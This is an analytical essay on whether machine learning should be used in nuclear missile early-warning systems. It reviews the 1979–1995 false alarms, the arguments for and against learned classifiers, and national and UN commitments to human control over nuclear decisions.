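Officers who watch for a nuclear attack also work from tracks and numbers on a screen, and they have only minutes to decide whether to believe them. Computers have sorted this data since the Cold War, and the United States is now exploring the use of machine learning. The best-known false alarms were not caused by machine learning, so much of the evidence about machine-learning warning systems has to come from other kinds of detector.

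### How a launch becomes a warning

A long-range missile burns its engines for about three to five minutes, and early-warning satellites in high orbits watch for the strong infrared radiation from its exhaust. On the US Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites, which entered service in the early 1970s, the sensor sweeps across the Earth once every ten seconds as the satellite spins. A rising missile appears as a bright spot that moves between sweeps, while a forest fire stays in place. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) describes how DSP automatically recognised infrared signatures to separate missile plumes from the background, and calls this a precursor of pattern recognition.

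When the engines burn out, the plume disappears and the missile coasts. Its path then depends almost entirely on gravity, so a ground radar that measures its position and speed can calculate roughly where it came from and where it will land. But radar pulses travel in nearly straight lines, so the missile first has to rise above the radar's horizon. A missile at height h comes into view at a distance along the ground of

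R × arccos(R / (R + h))

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, and the angle is in radians. The distance is about 1,100 kilometres for a missile 100 kilometres up, and 3,600 kilometres for one at 1,200 kilometres, near the top of a typical intercontinental flight. Radar confirmation of such a missile therefore usually comes minutes after the satellite report, and better software cannot remove that wait.

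The US military calls agreement between sensors that rely on different physics "dual phenomenology". Sunlit clouds can resemble a missile's plume to an infrared sensor but do not produce a missile's radar track, while space debris can produce a radar track but has no plume. Officers compare the two readings, judge whether they amount to an attack and report their assessment to commanders and, if necessary, the president. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and a missile launched from a submarine close to the coast can take less than 15.

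### Four false alarms

| Date and country | Technical cause | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, US | A recorded attack scenario entered the live warning system | Satellites and radars showed no launches |
| 3 June 1980, US | A faulty chip put false numbers into warning messages | Screens disagreed, and the sensors showed no launches |
| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Clouds reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensor | The duty officer doubted the alarm, and radar never confirmed it |
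| 25 January 1995, Russia | A research rocket resembled a submarine-launched missile on radar | Its path led away from Russia |

In 1979 warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified records. The institute's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked computer system at NORAD, the US–Canadian air defence command. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, according to a US diplomatic account from the time cited in Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*.

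Accounts of the response differ. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert. According to Eurasia Review, air-defence aircraft without nuclear weapons took off, but no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status. US diplomats had reason to play the incident down, so their version is not clearly more reliable.

The 1980 alarm came from a test of the communication lines. NORAD's computers constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, showed 2 missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Bomber crews started their engines before officers at NORAD established that the alarm was false. Defense Secretary Harold Brown accepted in a secret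 memo to President Jimmy Carter that year, reported by Time magazine, that automated warning could sometimes produce misleading indications, but he assured Carter that nobody would take irreversible action on ambiguous computer data.

In 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five US missiles. The satellites viewed the US missile fields at a shallow angle so that a plume would stand out against black space rather than sunlit cloud. The physicist Geoffrey Forden later explained that the Sun, a satellite and a missile field had lined up in a way that made this precaution fail. Messmer (2025) writes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the alarm because he thought a real US attack would involve far more than five missiles and he knew that the system was new and relatively untested. This account rests mainly on the later recollections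 of Petrov and his former commander rather than on released documents.

In 1995 a Russian radar near Murmansk detected a rocket rising from the coast of Norway. Norwegian and US scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the radar crew. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said he had for the first time used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president to military commanders.

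None of the four alarms involved a learned classifier, and nobody had set out to deceive the sensors.

### Whether a classifier would have helped

A classifier might have made the 1979 alarm worse. The alarm came from a recorded scenario that the military had written to look like a Soviet attack. Developers of a learned warning system would have to train it partly on simulated attacks, so it would probably have given such a recording a high score. Officers needed to know where the data had come from, which they could check by contacting the satellite and radar sites.

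A simple rule could have caught the 1980 error by comparing the number of missiles in each message with the number the sensors had reported. A learned system might have noticed the jumps from 2 to 200, but catching the error did not require one.

The 1983 Soviet false alarm is the best case for using machine learning in missile warning. A classifier trained on many examples of sunlight reflecting off high cloud might have recognised the reflections that caused it. But the satellites were new and the alignment of sun, cloud and satellite was rare, so those examples might not have existed. Engineers had foreseen reflections in general but still missed this version of the problem.

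In 1995 the radar correctly measured a real rocket, but the missing information, that it was a research rocket, was in a letter from Norway. A classifier with labels only for military missiles would have had to assign it one of those labels, as RAND's recognition models did with a Jeep for which they had no label.

### What is public about machine learning in warning

General Anthony J. Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (Stratcom), told the US Senate in March 2025 that the command would use machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" (*Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*, 2025). He described opportunities to move towards adopting it in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that adoption was still incomplete.

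Stratcom's commander, Richard Correll, has said that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst could, giving intelligence agencies more time to warn leaders. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he also said that AI would not replace humans in key decisions and that the US was "not where we need to be yet" in integrating new technologies.

Hays reports that the US is exploring AI to combine sensor data and to distinguish real threats from space debris or reflected sunlight, which caused the 1983 alarm. The US Missile Defense Agency has also experimented with learned methods for telling missile trajectories apart in cluttered surroundings. Hays adds that the US has made no explicit policy decision to use AI at the critical decision points of its nuclear command system. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, November 2026) still described existing early-warning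 systems as semi-automated and treated AI as a possible improvement.

Semi-automated systems need not involve machine learning, because engineers can write detection rules by hand. Public information does not show whether any warning system in service contains a learned classifier or, if one does, what data its developers trained it on and how often it makes errors. Even less is known about Russian and Chinese systems. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, says that Russia, China and the US increasingly accept the benefits of military AI, but that public statements about its use in their nuclear programmes are sparse.

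### The case for learned warning

The strongest argument for learned warning is that software can handle more data than people can, since no analyst can examine every sweep of every satellite. Messmer, of the London institute Chatham House, writes that a model can recognise patterns faster and analyse data more comprehensively than a person. But examining more readings also produces more false alarms, unless the false-alarm rate per reading falls. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

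Rautenbach argues that AI could reduce human errors because it feels neither anger nor fear. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The case gives this argument some support, because the US Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly shown the airliner climbing while crew members, who were under stress, reported it descending. Hays cites the same case as a warning about decisions made under time pressure.

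However, a learned system removes only some human errors. A person can still feed it exercise data by mistake or choose unsuitable training data. Rautenbach himself warns that trainers can pass on their biases, so that a system might give too much weight to an opponent's routine activity and report an attack. The software also does not calm the person who receives its output.

Messmer hopes that AI could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. How much time it could save depends on where the delay lies. Suppose a missile has a 30-minute flight. A satellite reports it one minute after launch, officers take two minutes to assess the report, and radar confirms the missile 12 minutes after launch. Software that assessed the satellite data instantly would deliver the first warning after one minute instead of three, but radar confirmation would still come after 12. Leaders who waited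 for confirmation would have no more time after it than before. They would gain two minutes if they acted on the first warning, but they would be acting without confirmation from a second sensor. Hays similarly warns that using automation to speed up the process could bypass the sensors needed for corroboration.

Correll's proposal could save intelligence agencies more time, possibly hours or days, because it concerns signs that appear before a launch, such as unusual movements at a base. But those signs are much more ambiguous than a plume, because the same movements can be part of an exercise or a defensive precaution.

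### The case against it

Rautenbach, Messmer and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, all object that developers have hardly any real attacks to use as training data. The objection is strongest if the classifier has to identify a nuclear attack, because no missile-warning sensor has ever recorded one. Much more data exists for a classifier that only has to recognise a rocket plume, because space agencies and companies attempt more than 200 orbital launches a year, armed forces test missiles, and Russia and Iran have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles in recent wars. Rautenbach accepts that extensive launch records exist for older missiles but expects developers to need simulated data for newer ones.

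Detecting every launch in a long test record would support a low miss rate only for similar launches, not for a new missile or for hundreds of launches at once through cloud and smoke. Missile developers also have reason to hide their newest designs, so the gaps in the data are unlikely to be random.

The concern about unusual inputs is well supported. Messmer notes that a crisis differs from peacetime, when developers collect most of their data. Opponents may disperse their forces, interfere with satellites and launch missiles from unfamiliar places, so the distribution shift would be largest when the warning mattered most. The radar classifiers lost most of their accuracy on new terrain, so such a shift can be severe. A launch classifier may not lose as much, because recognising a bright plume is easier than telling 40 vehicle types apart. However, operators could not treat high confidence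 scores as evidence that the classifier was still working.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also warns that opponents or third parties could spoof or hack early-warning algorithms. False radar echoes are possible in principle, but fooling an infrared satellite would require a source that moved and brightened like a rocket. Fooling both sensors with matching signals would be much harder than making a car radar report a phantom vehicle. A nuclear-armed state would also have little reason to convince its opponent that an attack was under way, since the opponent might retaliate. A third party could have a reason if it wanted two rivals to fight, and an attacker preparing a real strike would want to hide it.

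False data inside the network may be the more practical danger, because it does not have to deceive any sensor. The 1979 recording introduced such data by accident, and Eurasia Review describes how AI tools for military exercises could do the same today. One tool summarises an invented missile strike, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to propose an urgent response. If the exercise label is lost, an officer sees three reports that seem to confirm one another, although all three come from the same invented strike. The scenario is hypothetical, and no such error was reported in either of the two recent exercises the article discusses.

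Opaque scores would make such errors harder to find. Messmer says that a neural network's decisions, unlike those of a system that follows fixed rules, are difficult to understand and cannot necessarily be replicated. The claim about replication is too strong for most classifiers, because a network with fixed weights will normally give the same score for the same reading. The difficulty is in explaining the score. Petrov could question an alarm for five missiles because the number made no military sense to him, whereas a score of 0.97 would have given him nothing comparable to question.

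If a network merged satellite and radar data and gave officers only a combined score, a strong error in the satellite data might determine that score even though the radar showed nothing, much as camera patches misled car systems whose lidar was working normally. Officers could avoid this problem by keeping a separate decision from each sensor alongside any combined score.

Time pressure makes every other weakness more dangerous. Under a launch-on-warning policy, a state prepares to fire its missiles before the enemy's missiles arrive, so it may have to act on sensor data alone. Rautenbach attributes such a policy to the US and Russia. Gebara (2026), a US Air Force general, told Congress in April 2026 that China was shifting towards a similar posture. An operator with only minutes to decide is also more likely to accept the machine's answer (automation bias).

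*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives the main reply to these concerns, which is that militaries have little reason to automate warning completely because they want their systems to work, test them strictly and dislike losing control over escalation. The article argues that states are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI when they are confident that enough of their nuclear forces would survive an attack to retaliate. It adds that people tend to trust a new technology too much at first and may later trust it too little.

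This is a good reason to doubt that a secure nuclear power would let software decide whether to launch. It is less reassuring about errors that occur while people remain formally in charge, because a military can want a system to work and still leave a known fault in place. Tests before the 2003 Iraq war had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the US Army still sent it to war with crews who had learned to trust it.

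### Four possible jobs

How risky a learned system would be depends on its job in the warning chain.

| Job | Error it makes worse |
|---|---|
| Sorting data for analysts | Missed detections, when analysts never reach a real launch that the system ranked low |
| Adding an independent check | Missed detections if the check must agree, false alarms if it can raise an alarm alone |
| Suppressing alarms | Missed detections |
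| Issuing alarms | False alarms |

Agahi suggests that AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information, which is close to sorting. Sorting seems the safest use because analysts still make every judgment, but if they have time for only the top hundred items, the system in effect suppresses the rest. Designers can limit the damage by sending analysts a random sample of low-ranked items and by letting the existing detection rules raise an alarm whatever the learned score.

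An independent check needs its own source of data, because a cloud that misleads one classifier can also mislead a second one that examines the same satellite picture. Even a check that cannot start or stop an alarm may change the outcome, because officers may see its agreement with a false alarm as a second confirmation.

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in 1980 that the US warning system had produced 147 false alarms in 18 months, or about two a week, that were serious enough for officers to evaluate as possible attacks. A system that suppressed 95 percent of them would have left about seven. The officers would see that benefit immediately, but nobody could directly measure the risk of suppressing a real attack. Testers would need about 300 real attacks even to show that the system would suppress no more than 1 percent of them.

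They could use simulated attacks instead, but the result would depend on how well the simulations matched a real attack. An opponent who learned what the system suppressed could try to make a launch resemble it. A safer version would lower the priority of a doubtful alarm without removing it, and would never override a detection by both types of sensor.

Issuing alarms carries the greatest danger under launch on warning, because a false alarm could lead to a launch. Conventional systems can also raise false alarms, as they did between 1979 and 1983, but a learned system would add failures that its developers might not be able to predict or explain. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also raises the concern that a state that trusted its system completely might employ fewer watch officers, leaving nobody in Petrov's position. If a learned system could alert only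 the watch officers, and they had to wait for a second type of sensor to confirm the attack before informing leaders, a false alarm would mostly waste the officers' time.

Hays says most analysts would limit AI to supporting people and give it no launch authority. They could still disagree about its role in missile warning, because both sorting data and suppressing alarms can count as support.

### What states have promised

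On 16 November 2024, China and the US affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording covers the decision to launch but not missile warning. If a classifier falsely reported an attack and a president chose to retaliate, both states would still have met the commitment because a human controlled the decision.

The US has used broader language about its own forces. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Cotton repeated this in 2025. France and the UK have affirmed a similar policy. A warning informs the decision, so these promises should cover it, but they do not specify what the human must do. An officer who approved an alarm within seconds because the score was high might satisfy the wording. The promises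 apply even less clearly when software discards a warning, because there may be no later action for a human to control.

In section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The section lists the functioning of weapons, the checking of orders and the need for positive human action in carrying them out, but not missile warning.

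On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The text does not mention early warning, but the US counts detection, warning and the assessment of attacks among the functions of its own nuclear command, control and communications system. Under that definition, the demand covers warning as well as launch. The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems would not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves.

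The General Assembly resolution is not legally binding. According to the United Nations, 118 states voted in favour, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The opponents included the US, Russia, France, the UK, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained, which means that China abstained. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks.

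The votes show that these states have not accepted the broadest wording as a common standard. Several had already promised not to let software control nuclear weapons, so the votes are not evidence that they want it to. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda for 2026. At a meeting of its disarmament committee on 19 October that year, India supported the principle that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* reports. Like the US–China statement, this principle concerns the final decision.

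| Commitment or demand | Covers the launch decision | Covers warning |
|---|---|---|
| China and US, 2024 | Yes | No |
| US, 2022 and 2025 | Yes | Probably, as information for the decision |
| France and UK | Yes | Probably, for the same reason |
| US Congress, 2025 defence act | Yes, for carrying out orders | Not explicitly |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Yes | Yes, if warning counts as part of command and control |
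| India, 2026 | Yes | No |

Messmer proposes extending the US–China commitment to all nuclear-armed states, but this would still not cover missile warning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests possible agreements on human involvement in early-warning systems. Such an agreement could require that officers see each sensor's reading and that a person review any alarm before a learned system suppresses it. States could not easily verify compliance, because they cannot inspect each other's warning software.

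Rautenbach's proposal avoids that difficulty by moving away from launch on warning, or taking land-based missiles off high alert, so that leaders have to act less quickly and people have more time to examine what the software reports. A state that believes its land-based missiles would not survive an attack may reject this, because waiting could mean losing them. But a state that could still retaliate after an attack would have time to wait for the radar, telephone the sensor sites and find out whether another government had announced a rocket launch.
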